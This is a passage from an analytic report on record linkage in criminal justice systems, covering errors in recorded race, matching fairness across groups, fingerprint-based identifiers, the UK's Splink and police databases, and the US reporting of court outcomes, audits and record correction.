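More arrests in a group can also make the matching less accurate for its members. As in the no-fly test, the more records a group has in the file, the more strangers' convictions the software can wrongly attach to any one member.

### When the race field is wrong

An agency has to know which group each person belongs to before it can tell whether matching works worse for some groups. Justice agencies often record race and ethnicity badly. In *Race and Ethnicity (Mis)measurement in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, Finlay, Luh and Mueller-Smith (2024) compared agency records with Census Bureau data, most of which came from people themselves or their families. The two sources differed for 17% of defendants and 10% of prisoners. Most of the mismatches involved people identified in the Census data as Hispanic, Asian, Pacific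 Islander, American Indian or Alaska Native.

Some agencies record race by asking the person, others copy state records, and others rely on what an official sees, according to *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019). A person's recorded race can change even within a single jurisdiction. The FBI's national incident data have had a separate field for ethnicity only since 2012. *Racial Disparities in the Enforcement of Marijuana Violations in the US* (2022) notes that the field is optional and some agencies leave it out. Rodriguez (2021), in *Why Are Jails Still Failing to Accurately Track Race and Ethnicity?*, wrote that nobody knew how many Hispanic people police arrest or jails hold in the United States.

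Random errors in the race field make a gap in recall between racial groups look smaller than it is. Suppose two groups are the same size, and the linkage finds 95% of true matches in one (its recall) and 80% in the other. If an agency puts 17% of each group in the wrong category, an audit will find recall of about 92.5% and 82.5%, so the gap will appear to be about 10 percentage points instead of 15.

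The records that are hardest to match may also drop out of the audit. Barboi and colleagues counted a pair toward a racial group only if both records gave the same race. But race was missing from 62% of the records in the state health network, and ethnicity from 84%. Results varied most among pairs with missing or conflicting details. If a matching program also compares race, conflicting entries lower the pair's match weight and exclude it from the audit.

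When records don't include a person's race, some researchers guess it from the surname. In *Who Gets Counted?* (2026), tools that used only the surname were right for 63.5% of a sample of North Carolina voters. The sample deliberately included many minority voters, so the figure would differ for the whole state. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) found that such tools are especially unreliable for women who have taken a partner's surname.

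Guessing race from surnames is a particular problem when auditing record linkage, because a new surname can cause both a missed link and a wrong guess about race. If Dana Reyes becomes Dana Miller, the software may fail to link her records, and the race tool may classify her as Hispanic in one and white in the other. Nothing in the audit would then show that the software had split a Hispanic woman's history. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus 2019) showed that guesses of this kind generally can't establish the exact size of a disparity, only a range of sizes that fit the data.

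### Should groups have different thresholds?

If an agency finds that it misses more matches in one group, it could accept weaker evidence when linking that group's records. The argument is that the same match weight can mean different things for different groups. A changed surname is weaker evidence against a match for women than for men, so using a single threshold may unintentionally require stronger evidence to link women's records.

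The weights that Harron and colleagues calculated by age, sex and ethnic group avoid the need for separate thresholds. In their simulation, 8.8% of patients returned to hospital. Ordinary weights gave an estimate of 7.4%, and the group-specific weights gave 8.7%. Moslemi and Milani instead adjust the scores after matching. The simpler of their two methods ranks each group's scores and moves scores of equal rank to a common value, so that any threshold links the same share of pairs in both groups.

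Linking an equal share of each group's record pairs is a poor goal for criminal histories. A group with more repeat arrests has more true matches, so forcing the shares to be equal would hide some true matches or create false ones. Shahbazi and colleagues also consider this standard unsuitable for finding duplicate records. Moslemi and Milani's second method comes closer to what a court needs because it adjusts probable matches and probable non-matches separately, but it can go wrong where the program has put pairs in the wrong category.

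A lower threshold also harms some of the group it should help. In the invented example, suppose the county lowers group B's threshold until the search finds 95% of its past arrests, and this doubles the share of first-time defendants who get a stranger's history, from 4% to 8%. That may be worthwhile if the county uses the list to decide who gets housing, but if it uses the list to decide who stays in jail, 40 more of every 1,000 first-time defendants would be held because of someone else's arrests. Another objection is that the county would treat two pairs of records with equally strong evidence differently because of race, and that the race field is often wrong.

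*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) suggests a compromise between these positions, although it discusses risk scores, not record linkage. It supports using traits such as sex where they make an estimate more accurate, then treating people with the same estimated risk alike. For record linkage, this would mean using group-specific weights but the same match-probability threshold for everyone. That seems easier to defend than separate thresholds, at least for sex and age. For race, the weights would still depend on a field that agencies fill in badly.

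Other repairs don't require knowing anyone's race. An agency can keep aliases, store both surnames and search for each, and treat January 1 birth dates as weak evidence. It can also lower the threshold for sending pairs to a human reviewer without lowering the one for linking them automatically. Barboi and colleagues warn that unfamiliar names can bias reviewers' decisions too, so reviewers need to know the naming customs involved.

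## Fingerprints, person numbers and shared registers

Fingerprints stay the same when a person marries, moves or gives a false name. Suppose the Dallas County jail books Dana Reyes under her married name, Dana Miller. The jail sends her prints to the Texas repository, which matches them to those from her theft arrest and returns the same SID. The two arrests are now in one history, without anyone having to decide whether a matching birth date outweighs a different surname.

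Fingerprints also link records that matching software would miss, such as the 4.8% of true matches that blocking excluded in the Texas files. Gross and Mueller-Smith doubt that any program comparing names could have linked these records. They suggest that the mismatches come from aliases or from entry errors that attach one person's prints to someone else's record. They cite evaluations in which the best fingerprint systems had missed-match and false-match rates of about 0.1%. By comparison, the Florida name check missed 11.7% of people with records.

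Fingerprints can't help if nobody took them at the arrest, or if a court never reported the outcome. A number based on fingerprints works only in the systems that use it. Harris County gives each defendant such a number, and the Texas prisons use the SID. Many people have both, but no table shows which county number belongs to which SID. Gross and Mueller-Smith therefore had to match records within each file and could not link the two files.

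### How the national index finds a record

An assessor depends on the Interstate Identification Index to find arrests in other states. The FBI's *IAFIS/NGI Biometric Interoperability*, a privacy assessment, describes the index as a set of pointers. For each person, it holds names, aliases, birth date, physical description, FBI number and the SID from each state that has a record. The records of arrests and outcomes stay in the files of the states and the FBI.

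Suppose police have also arrested Reyes in Oklahoma. After a name search finds her entry, the assessor uses her FBI number to request her records, and Texas and Oklahoma each supply their part of her history. If the jail submits her fingerprints instead, the FBI compares them with its criminal file and can find her number even though her surname has changed.

The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *National Fingerprint File (NFF)* describes a system in which some states send the FBI a person's prints only after their first arrest there and keep the records of later arrests themselves. This avoids a second copy that can go out of date, but it relies on the state to recognize a returning person. If the state mistakenly issues that person a second SID, it will presumably treat the arrest as a first one and send the prints, which gives the FBI a chance to notice the duplicate. The FBI's *Interstate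 Identification Index (III)/National Fingerprint File (NFF) Operational and Technical Manual* (2005) includes procedures for merging duplicate records and for audits that keep the files synchronized.

Even very large fingerprint files can now be searched. The FBI's file has 200 million fingerprint records and handles more than 5.2 million searches a month, according to Biometric Update's *FBI seeks industry input on biometric algorithms for NGI modernization*.

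### Two fingerprint systems at the border

Fingerprints can link two files only if someone searches both. In 1999 the FBI introduced IAFIS, an automated system that used rolled prints of all ten fingers. Immigration officers had to process large groups quickly, so their separate system, IDENT, used flat prints of two fingers. The two agencies had discussed joining the systems since the early 1990s. But according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Follow-up Review of the FBI's Progress Toward Biometric Interoperability* (2006), they disagreed about how many fingers to print, and at first the systems could not share information.

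In 1999 the Border Patrol caught Rafael Resendez-Ramirez, a Mexican citizen whom US police wanted for murder, and released him into Mexico. IDENT did not show that he was wanted. According to the FBI, an IAFIS search would have. He returned to the United States and murdered four people. The inspector general published a review of the case in March 2000.

The same gap led to another murder a few years later. In 2002 the Border Patrol twice detained Victor Manuel Batres and sent him back to Mexico without learning of his extensive criminal record. He then crossed the border again and raped two nuns in Oregon, killing one of them.

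Better matching would not have helped in either case, because nobody searched the FBI's file. The FBI cites both as reasons for joining the systems, but two cases don't show how often border agents released someone whom police wanted.

Congress called for IDENT to be integrated with the FBI's fingerprint system in 1999 and again after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In late 2004 the Department of Homeland Security, which had taken over IDENT, was still requesting a full FBI search for fewer than 1% of the foreign visitors it fingerprinted. It checked most of the others against IDENT and extracts from the FBI's file. The main dispute, over how many fingers to print, ended in May 2005, when the department agreed to take ten prints.

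After more than a decade of disagreement, the agencies planned to join the systems in stages, with the technical work taking less than five years. In the first stage, due in September 2006, each agency would search copies of selected records from the other, including about 800,000 FBI warrants and 390,000 records of people removed at the border. The inspector general expected that by December 2009 a single request would search everything in both systems.

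### A research database that learned from fingerprints

Fingerprints can also help indirectly, by giving software examples of how one person's recorded name and birth date vary. The Criminal Justice Administrative Records System (CJARS), a research database at the University of Michigan, uses them this way. CJARS collects records from police, courts, prisons and probation agencies in many states and works out which belong to the same person. The US Census Bureau then replaces the names with anonymous codes, so researchers can combine criminal histories with other data, such as income. The database is for research only, so an assessor can't use it to look up a defendant.

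Its matching model is the random forest that Gross and Mueller-Smith trained on a million pairs of Texas records labelled using fingerprints. The table compares this model with a fixed rule that links two records if they agree exactly on at least five of six details: first, middle and last name, and day, month and year of birth.

| Group | True matches found, fixed rule | True matches found, trained model | Links that were wrong, fixed rule | Links that were wrong, trained model |
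|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 76% | 89% | 7% | 7% |
| Men | 79% | 90% | 8% | 6% |
| Women | 68% | 88% | 3% | 10% |
| White people | 81% | 93% | 4% | 6% |
| Black people | 80% | 91% | 3% | 5% |
| Hispanic people | 73% | 93% | 12% | 7% |

The trained model helps most for women and Hispanic people, the groups for whom the fixed rule did worst. It finds 20 percentage points more of the true matches in both groups, but for women the share of wrong links also rises from 3% to 10%. The model presumably gives a changed surname less weight for women, which also makes it more likely to confuse two women who share a first name and birth date.

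Overall recall, at 89%, is lower than recall for any of the three racial and ethnic groups, so the remaining pairs must have much lower recall. These may include pairs in which the two records give different races. Leaving such pairs out of the groups would make the results by group look better than they should.

The model's threshold also suits research better than decisions about individuals. Gross and Mueller-Smith set it at 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, the value that best balanced missed and false matches. If the score is read as a probability, the model links some pairs of records that are more likely to belong to different people than to the same person.

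It is also uncertain how well a model trained on Texas defendants and prisoners works for other people. The most useful test linked Washington State voter registrations from 2008 and 2012. The model found 88% of the true matches, and 92% of its links were correct, almost the same as in Texas. This is encouraging because half the voters were women, compared with 20% of the Harris County defendants and 12% of the Texas prisoners.

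But voters have little reason to give a false name, so the test provides little evidence about aliases outside Texas. The researchers could detect only false matches in their test on prisoners in nine other states, and their test on death records used artificial errors. Neither test included people who had received only a citation.

Few agencies could train a similar model themselves. With fewer than 250,000 labeled pairs, results varied a surprising amount from one training sample to another. An agency with fewer fingerprint-based labels than that might do better to use the Texas model and test it on the known matches it has.

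### Splink and the search for a shared record in England and Wales

In England and Wales, prisons and probation are part of the same government service but identify people by different numbers. Technical documentation from the Ministry of Justice describes software that searches both systems for a likely match and adds the prison number to the person's probation record. The systems can then use that number to exchange information about the person, although a wrong match would put a stranger's prison number on the record.

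For larger tasks, the ministry built Splink, the free matching program that Dasanaike tested on North Carolina voters. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Splink Master Record*, existing free programs, including fastLink, could not handle tens or hundreds of millions of records. Splink uses the Fellegi-Sunter model and estimates its weights by expectation-maximization, so it doesn't need labeled pairs. The prison, probation and criminal court systems hold about 27 million records before duplicates are removed, including 19.6 million from the magistrates' courts.

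Researchers benefit from these links through Data First, the Ministry of Justice's program of linked datasets. It covers magistrates' courts, the Crown Court, prisons and probation, according to the ministry's *Data First* (2024). The program uses Splink to link people across these systems, according to the ministry's *Data First (Splink)*. In June 2024 the ministry added a section on the limitations of data linking to its public guidance.

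The ministry's own analysts used to wait up to a year for linked data, which staff matched by fixed rules. They now get updated links every week.

Staff also use Splink in individual cases. It helps them find a defendant's probation records before a sentencing hearing. In a pilot in Essex, it finds the Police National Computer numbers of people on probation, which the ministry sends to the police every day to check for new arrests. A probation officer could miss an arrest if Splink fails to find a match, or attribute a stranger's arrest to someone on probation if the match is false.

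The ministry's *Splink Master Record* gives no missed-match or false-match rates for any of these uses. Staff label samples of record pairs by hand and check pairs near the threshold, but the ministry treats the labels as only a rough guide because reviewers disagree and can't be sure whether two records belong to the same person. That caution is reasonable, but the ministry could learn more by testing Splink on people whose police numbers already link their records.

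The ministry acknowledges that matching may be less accurate for some groups. It has studied the problem and believes Splink is no worse in this respect than earlier methods, but it gives no accuracy figures by group. When removing duplicates from prison data, Splink also compares ethnicity, nationality, height and weight. These details can help separate two people with the same name, but inconsistent entries can hide a true match.

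Prisons, probation and courts don't yet appear to share a single operational record for each person. The Ministry of Justice is building one, called the Core Person Record. A minister told Parliament in March 2024 that work had begun (Ministry of Justice, *Administration of Justice*, 2024). The service was running on the ministry's live systems by July 2025 (Ministry of Justice, *hmpps-person-record-prod*, 2025), but the ministry's *Splink Master Record*, from about the same time, described it as a pilot.

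When staff create or change a record in one system, the service uses Splink to predict in real time whether it belongs to a person already recorded in another. In November 2025, a minister told Parliament that early testing had shown more accurate and timely information for staff (Ministry of Justice, *Prisoners' Release*, 2025). Asked whether Splink could prevent prisons from releasing people by mistake, the minister said that it might help indirectly, by keeping warrants and license conditions attached to the right person, but that the ministry had not evaluated this.

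Later documents suggest that a complete shared identity is still some way off. In June 2026 the government published the *Person Data Standard Alpha Release* (2026), a draft standard for recording personal details consistently across organizations. An accompanying document, *Person Standard Use Case* (2026), uses the prison and probation service's person record as an example of where the standard could help. On its undated page *Single Offender Identity*, the Ministry of Justice describes one identity for each person as a "long-term vision" and the Core Person Record as a foundation for it.

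### Police plans to share more data

The Core Person Record does not include police files, but UK police chiefs plan to link those on a much larger scale. Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* describes the National Data Integration and Exploitation Service, which the National Police Chiefs' Council announced in 2026. The service would let local forces search one another's intelligence and data from seized phones. Its "police data factory" would pool records from more than 50 agencies with data from the Ministry of Justice, the Home Office and other partners for analysts to study and report on. An early notice to suppliers put the cost at £75 million to £250 million over five years.

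Scattered records are a problem for the police. London's Metropolitan Police alone has 2,200 datasets in more than 600 systems. An official leading the project told Computer Weekly that the aim was to bring data together when necessary, rather than to build one national platform or collect more data. The police chiefs also said that government departments would not see operational data or intelligence. Computer Weekly does not explain how the service would decide which records belong to the same person, or how often it might be wrong.

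Part of the work has already begun. Statewatch's *UK hands millions to BAE Systems for police data plans* reports that a subsidiary of the arms company BAE Systems has won two government contracts worth more than £3.6 million in total. The first included designs for linking police data with other agencies' data. Statewatch campaigns for civil liberties and opposes the plans, but its description of that contract comes from the Home Office's reply to a freedom of information request.

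Twelve of the 43 police forces in England and Wales have also tried Nectar, a tool from the US company Palantir that brings a force's existing data into one view. Bedfordshire Police told Computer Weekly that disclosures about domestic violence had trebled as a result of the pilot. Computer Weekly did not compare Bedfordshire with similar forces that did not use the tool, so the rise could have other causes. *Revealed* reported in September 2026 that the five forces in the East Midlands were ending their involvement (Amin, 2026). The other seven are in the east of England, where Bedfordshire leads the pilot.

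### Linking encrypted records

Agencies can also link records without showing each other names, using a technique called privacy-preserving record linkage. In the simplest version, each agency uses the same formula and secret key to turn a person's name and birth date into a code. An outside party without the key then compares the codes. Identical details give the same code, but "Reyes" and "Reyez" give completely different ones, so this version misses every true match that exact matching would miss.

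A more flexible method encodes small pieces of each name:

1. The program splits the name into overlapping pairs of characters, with a blank at each end. "Reyes" becomes _R, RE, EY, YE, ES and S_.
2. For each pair, secret formulas select a few positions in a long row of zeros and change them to ones.
3. The outside party compares two rows by counting the ones they have in the same positions.

"Reyes" and "Reyez" share four of their six pairs, so about two-thirds of their ones coincide, and the outside party can treat the names as similar without reading them. "Reyes" and "Miller" share no pairs, so their rows overlap only by chance. A changed surname is therefore no easier to match when the names are encoded than when they are in plain text.

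The method may also expose common names, because they produce common patterns. Someone who obtains a large file may be able to guess that its most frequent pattern stands for Smith or Garcia. Doubtful pairs are also hard to review, because the reviewer sees only codes. To check a pair properly, someone has to go back to the names, which gives up some of the privacy.

A US pilot in 2026 is examining whether justice agencies could use this kind of linkage in practice. RTI International, the research institute running the pilot, reports in *Modeling the Criminal Case Process with State and Local Data* that the technique is mature and reliable. The agencies' data are a bigger obstacle, because identifying details vary widely in availability, format and consistency. RTI's preliminary finding is that privacy methods alone cannot solve this. If two agencies record different birth dates for the same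 person, the records will still differ after encryption.

Legal review and data-sharing agreements can also delay or stop a project. RTI has therefore decided to document failed attempts as findings. So far it has reported lessons from planning, but no figures on how many records the method links correctly.

### The case against one register

The main objection to a shared register is that it makes surveillance easier and spreads a false match to everyone who uses it. Both concerns grow as more agencies join.

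Linked fingerprint systems in the US can extend a search beyond its original purpose. A county jail sends prints to the FBI to identify the person it has booked and find earlier arrests. Under the arrangement the FBI describes, a match in the immigration file also alerts Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which may investigate and start removal proceedings. An arrest for shoplifting can therefore lead to an immigration case, even if the court later dismisses the charge. The arrangement also allows the two agencies to expand the data they share.

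Privacy groups fear a similar expansion in the United Kingdom. Design proposals for the police service include linking criminal justice data to an identification number that the Department for Education is testing for children. When Computer Weekly asked whether this could give police data on every schoolchild, neither the police chiefs nor the Home Office answered. One system that supplies data to Nectar held more than 1,000 records on people who had not been charged with a crime. Internal Bedfordshire documents rated the risk of unnecessary or disproportionate processing as "medium".

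Suppose five agencies match records separately, and each has a 1% chance of falsely matching a particular person to a stranger's conviction. If the errors are independent, the person has a 4.9% chance of at least one wrong file, but almost no chance that all five are wrong. With one shared register and the same error rate, the chance of a false match is 1%, but all five agencies would see the wrong conviction.

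The average number of wrong files is the same whether agencies keep separate files or share a register, but errors are easier to notice when the files are separate. A probation officer might see a conviction that is missing from the court's file and ask why. With a shared register, every agency sees the same mistake and may take the agreement as confirmation.

One correction to a shared register can fix the record for every agency that uses it. The register may also contain fewer errors to begin with if it holds more addresses, aliases and numbers to compare than any single agency has.

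Supporters of linking can answer the surveillance concern by pointing to limits on who sees the data. The Interstate Identification Index leaves full histories with the agencies that hold them. The weekly links that Splink produces for analysts contain no names or other personal identifiers, and the Ministry of Justice lets only authorized staff see those identifiers. In the US, the immigration fingerprint system may not keep an arrested person's details if a search there finds no match. These limits reduce casual access, but most are rules that officials can change. They also do little for someone who objects to what authorized users do with the data.

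The most useful safeguard against false matches is a merge that staff can undo. A register can keep each agency's original record and store the links between records separately. If it wrongly combines Dana Reyes's records with her brother Daniel's, staff can remove the link and recover both histories. If the register has instead overwritten Daniel's name and birth date with Dana's, staff may not be able to separate the records. The Ministry of Justice trains staff to merge and unmerge records by hand, and they can store an override so that Splink does not repeat the mistake.

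The effects of a merge remain after staff separate the records. A judge may already have detained Dana because of Daniel's record, and another agency may have saved a copy of the combined history. A register would need to log who had received that history so that staff could warn them.

Human review can catch some false matches before they spread. The research assistants who labeled pairs for Gross and Mueller-Smith found 92% of the true matches, and 4% of the pairs they called matches were wrong. On other pairs chosen by the same blocking rules, the trained model found 95% of the true matches, and 7% of its links were wrong. The assistants' 4% is rough because it amounts to only six or seven wrong pairs.

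The Ministry of Justice leaves most matching to Splink, but in some uses staff see a list of possible matches and make the final choice. Staff review seems sensible for any link that could affect a decision about someone's liberty. If the reviewer is still unsure, the register can show the doubtful record separately and mark it as unconfirmed, much as some US states do with court outcomes that no fingerprint supports. An assessor could then check with the court before counting it.

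## Reporting duties, funding, audits and the right to correct a record

A register can link every record to the right person and still lack a conviction because the court never reported it. Reporting takes staff time, and the reporting office gets little from it. A Dallas court that sends an outcome to the Texas repository already has that outcome in its own files. The report helps others, such as an assessor who scores the defendant two years later, a judge in Oklahoma or an employer. Goggins and DeBacco count 15.5 million of the 24 million fingerprint records that state repositories processed in 2022 as being for jobs, licenses and other purposes outside criminal justice.

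If entering an outcome takes five minutes, entering the 4.2 million that were waiting at the end of 2022 would take 350,000 hours, or about a year's work for 175 people.

An office that neglects its records rarely suffers for it, because the harm appears elsewhere, often years later. Police Professional's *Police data still falls short* quotes David Stevens telling a conference of British police chiefs that "there are no penalties for feeding garbage into a computer". A progress report had just found that 39% of forces were not following the statutory rules for entering data.

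### The allegations against Ian Huntley

In August 2002 Ian Huntley, a school caretaker in Soham, Cambridgeshire, murdered two ten-year-old girls, Holly Wells and Jessica Chapman. Police in Humberside, where he had lived before, already knew of a series of sexual allegations against him. The government asked Sir Michael Bichard, a former senior civil servant, to find out why none of this had come up when the school hired him.

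The Bichard Inquiry's report (2004) lists eight alleged sexual offenses by Ian Huntley between 1995 and 1999, none of which led to a conviction. Officers mostly handled each allegation separately and entered little about them in the force's intelligence system. In 1999 one officer noticed the pattern and wrote a report describing Huntley as a serial sex attacker, but the force deleted it about a year later. Better name matching would have done little to connect these events, because most of them were not recorded where a search could find them.

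The vetting check in late 2001 failed in a different way. Huntley applied for the job as Ian Nixon, using his mother's maiden name, but he wrote on the form that he had also been called Huntley. The inquiry concluded that Cambridgeshire police had almost certainly searched the Police National Computer for Nixon only. The police believed they had also faxed Humberside asking it to check its local records, but the inquiry thought they had probably never sent the fax.

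Avoiding this missed match required no software, since the other name was on the form. But a search for Huntley would probably have shown only an old burglary charge that never went to trial, because the national computer, the main database of criminal records, did not collect allegations like those in Humberside.

Forces did not keep the national computer up to date either. *Police National Computer data quality and timeliness* (2002), by HMIC, the official inspectorate of police forces, reports an inspection that began in March 2001, a few months before Huntley's check. HMIC found that none of the 48 forces it examined met the two main standards for entering data, and it blamed the way forces worked rather than the computer.

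### A shared database and its gaps

The inquiry recommended a national system for sharing police intelligence, which can include allegations that never led to a charge. This led to the Police National Database, which opened in 2011 and is separate from the Police National Computer. It combines more than 230 local sets of records on crime, custody, domestic abuse and child abuse. An officer in Cambridgeshire can use it to find an allegation that police recorded in Humberside, if Humberside has uploaded it.

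The database's builders had planned for 250 million records, but by 2013 it already held more than 1.8 billion, according to the former Association of Chief Police Officers (ACPO, 2013). By 2021 the database held more than 4 billion pieces of intelligence, according to the National Audit Office's *The National Law Enforcement Data Programme* (2021).

The total can be large even if some forces are not contributing. In 2013 HMIC reviewed how three forces had handled allegations, received between 1964 and 2008, of sexual offenses by the television presenter Jimmy Savile. It found enough mistakes to order a wider inspection of whether the same thing could happen again. HMIC's *Building the Picture* (2015) reports the results of a survey of all 43 forces in England and Wales and visits to 13 of them.

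Forces may depart from the national guidance on managing information, but HMIC expected them to write down why. Only three of the 13 forces had done so. Four had a force-wide policy on handling sensitive information, but HMIC found no evidence that any of them checked whether staff followed it. HMIC was especially worried by the lack of proper audits, because a force that does not review its records may destroy information it should keep.

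A gap in the national database can open unintentionally, as happened at Nottinghamshire Police. In March 2014, the force switched to a new intelligence system that could not send intelligence to the database. When inspectors visited that June, the force had sent none since the switch, though it still sent its other four types of records every day. Officers in Nottinghamshire could search their own intelligence as before. Other forces' searches of the national database would run normally but miss any intelligence Nottinghamshire had recorded after the switch.

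The force also had trouble connecting its own records. Its search tool did not cover all of them, so staff had to search separately for records of domestic abuse and child abuse. Two allegations against one man could still be in different systems at the same force ten years after the Bichard report.

These inspections looked at procedures and uploads, but none seems to have measured how often a search of the national database misses records of the person an officer is looking for, the figure a vetting officer would most need.

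### Replacing the database

In 2016 the Home Office began a program to replace the Police National Computer and the Police National Database with a single system. The National Audit Office found that by 2021 the estimated cost had risen from £671 million to £1.1 billion, and that the Home Office had dropped the Database from the plan. The program's aims had changed several times, and converting the Computer's data to fit the new design had proved harder than expected. The police and other users would have to pay £443 million, or 97%, of the increase, although the Home Office made the decisions.

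Police forces also choose their own computer systems, generally without direction from the Home Office. This makes a case like Nottinghamshire's more likely, because each force that replaces its software has to rebuild the connection to the national database.

A later attempt to modernize the database also failed. In *Letter from the Permanent Secretary relating to the Police National Database transformation*, Davies (2026) told a parliamentary committee about a £35.1 million project to move the database to the cloud. The plan assumed that developers could reuse 80% of the existing code, but they managed only 20%. The Home Office paused the work in June 2025, left its contract with the supplier and planned to spend £20.3 million to keep the present system running for another five to ten years. For linkage, the most worrying part of the delay may be that the upgrade was also supposed to replace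 the database's name-matching software, which is no longer supported.

### Federal money with conditions

In the United States, the federal government cannot simply run the states' repositories, so it pays states to improve them. The main source of funding is the National Criminal History Improvement Program, which the Bureau of Justice Statistics has run since 1995. The United States Code's *Criminal Justice Identification, Information, and Communication* (2015) describes a related grant program that must be consistent with the improvement program. States can use the money for fingerprint scanners, for example, or for court computer systems that report dispositions to the repository and the FBI.

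To receive the money, a state must assure the Attorney General that it can supply information to the national background check system for gun buyers. It also needs a strategy for sharing information among police, prosecutors, courts, prisons and probation, and the people writing the application must ask the chief of the state's highest court for advice. The federal government pays at most 90% of the cost unless the Attorney General waives the limit. Congress authorized $250 million a year for 2002 through 2007, though an authorization allows spending without providing the money.

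These conditions concern plans and capabilities, and none requires a state to report a set share of its outcomes, such as 90%. A state could meet them all and still have court clerks who send no outcomes.

Federal regulations require states whose record systems have received certain federal funds to have outcomes in the repository within 90 days. But Kansas and Indiana took far longer to receive felony outcomes in 2022. A state can miss the deadline for years without an obvious penalty, so busy clerks have little reason to change.

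Congress passed the Fix NICS Act of 2018 after the Sutherland Springs shooting and the Air Force's reporting failure. The act tried to add consequences for failing to submit records to NICS, the background check system for gun buyers. It requires federal agencies to certify twice a year whether they are submitting the records they should, and through fiscal year 2022 it barred bonuses for political appointees at agencies that fell short. States have to draw up plans with yearly goals, and those that meet the goals get preference for grants.

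The federal part of the law is stronger because it penalizes the people in charge when reporting is poor. It should also help prevent failures like the one at Holloman, where investigators did not know they had to send fingerprints, since an agency that must certify its reporting has to find out whether anyone is doing it. The incentive for states is weaker because a court clerk in Mississippi will hardly notice if the state loses its preference for a grant.

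### Did reporting improve?

The average share of arrests with a recorded outcome rose slightly between 2020 and 2022, but fewer states than in 1997 had outcomes for most of their recent arrests. Federal grants were available throughout, but neither comparison can show what they achieved.

The recent rise does not clearly come from better reporting either. Repositories received nearly 13.4 million final outcomes in 2022, 5% more than in 2020, but the number of arrest fingerprint records they received rose by 13% over the same period. Part of the difference is due to delay, because someone arrested in 2022 may not have had a trial by the end of the year.

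Automation has probably helped. In 2022, 43 states received at least some court outcomes electronically, and 26 received at least 90% of them that way. Federal money can pay for these connections, but states also fund them themselves, and new court software often includes them. Goggins and DeBacco also mention budget cuts at some repositories. If a state received a federal grant and cut its own spending by the same amount, the grant would have kept the repository from getting worse, but the percentages would not have improved.

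Comparing states that received large and small grants would not show whether grants improve records, because states with poor records may ask for more money. That would make grants appear to cause poor records. A fairer test would fund similar counties at different times and compare how many of their convictions reached the repository while only some had funding. The survey can't be used for this comparison because it gives one figure for each state.

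### Where an audit should start

Federal regulations also require states to audit a random sample of their agencies every year. The problems an audit can find depend on which file the auditor starts from.

An auditor who starts with arrests in the repository can find missing outcomes, but not convictions whose arrests never entered the file. Starting with court files makes it possible to find those too. Suppose an auditor draws 400 convictions at random from court files and finds 340 of them in the right person's state history. The repository then has about 85% of the court's convictions, give or take 3.5 percentage points. The other 60 cases also show where the process failed. Some will have no fingerprints, others will be in a holding file, and the clerk may never have sent the rest.

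This kind of audit tests the combined result of reporting and linkage, which is what matters to a defendant. It is also fairly cheap, since 400 cases are enough to distinguish a county where 85% of convictions are found from one where 95% are. The auditor still has to confirm, preferably through fingerprints, that each conviction is attached to the right person, because one filed under the wrong person would otherwise count as found.

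### How a person can correct a record

People know their own history, so they can find some errors that an audit misses. Federal regulations give them the right to see their criminal history and challenge it. Suppose a prosecutor dropped a case against Dana Reyes, but the repository still shows the arrest without an outcome. Reyes could challenge that record.

1. Reyes asks the state repository or the FBI for a copy of her record. She normally has to give fingerprints, so that the office can be sure whose record it is releasing.
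2. She identifies the mistake and sends proof if she has any, such as a certified document from the court or prosecutor.
3. The repository or the FBI asks the agency that supplied the entry, because it usually cannot change another agency's decision by itself.
4. If that agency confirms the mistake, the repository corrects the entry and tells the criminal justice agencies that received the wrong version.

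The third step repeats the original problem, because the prosecutor's office that never reported the outcome now has to look it up, again for someone else's benefit. If the file no longer exists, Reyes may have no way to prove the outcome.

A person with a stranger's conviction on their record can dispute it more easily if the conviction is tied to fingerprints, because a comparison will show that the prints are not theirs. If the court matched the case by name, there may be no prints to compare, and the person has to rely on an old address, a photograph or proof of having been somewhere else.

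The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires private background check companies to investigate disputes, generally within 30 days. It also requires an employer to give an applicant a copy of the report before turning them down because of it, so the applicant can at least learn that there is something to dispute. In the United Kingdom, the Data Protection Act 2018 gives people a right to see and correct the data that police hold on them, with exceptions such as when disclosure would harm an investigation.

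To dispute a risk score, a defendant has to dispute the record behind it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a commercial risk score, at sentencing even though the company kept its formula secret. The court reasoned in part that the defendant could check whether the information about his criminal history was correct. With the PSA, a defense lawyer can also recalculate the score, because the points are public.

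Time is the main difficulty at a bail hearing, because the hearing may take place within a day or two of the arrest and a correction at the repository can take weeks. A lawyer who has the court's own document can show it to the judge, but the error will remain in the state file and may affect the next score unless someone also asks the repository to fix it.

### Errors that nobody disputes

Whether a person reports an error depends on what it does to them.

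| Error | Likely effect | Will the person notice and object? |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's conviction in the history | Higher score, lost job | Often, if they see the record |
| A dismissal missing from the history | Case may look open | Often, if they see the record |
| Their own conviction missing | Lower score | Rarely, and they have no reason to object |
| An earlier case missing from a system that offers help | No offer | Almost never, because they do not know about the list |

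Someone whose conviction is missing from an assessment may not see the form. If they do, they may reasonably think the conviction was too old or too minor to count. Even if they mentioned it to the assessor, their PSA score would not change.

This makes complaints a misleading guide to how well a system works. Suppose a county has 100 people with a stranger's conviction on their record and 100 people whose own conviction is missing. If 40 people in the first group complain and get their records corrected, and nobody in the second group complains, the county has received 40 complaints about false matches and none about missed ones. Officials might conclude that the software links records too readily and raise its threshold for a match, which would produce more missed matches.

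Prosecutors, and sometimes victims, can object when a history omits earlier contacts, but they usually rely on the same files. So an agency has to look for missed matches itself.

### Prisoners released by mistake

British prisons have recently made several errors that the people affected had no reason to report. On October 24, 2025, staff at Chelmsford prison released Hadush Kebatu, an asylum seeker serving a 12-month sentence for sexual offenses, instead of handing him over for deportation. The government asked Dame Lynne Owens, a former head of the National Crime Agency, to investigate.

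Kebatu's case does not seem to have been a failure to identify him or find his record. *Independent Review into Releases in Error* (Owens, 2026) reports that the prison's governor had approved his deportation, an immigration officer had served him with the order, and officials had booked his flight. An officer had also put him in the cell normally used for deportations. According to Newswav's *Almost 200 prisoners released ‘in error’ last year in UK’s ‘broken’ jail*, the review criticized poor communication between staff.

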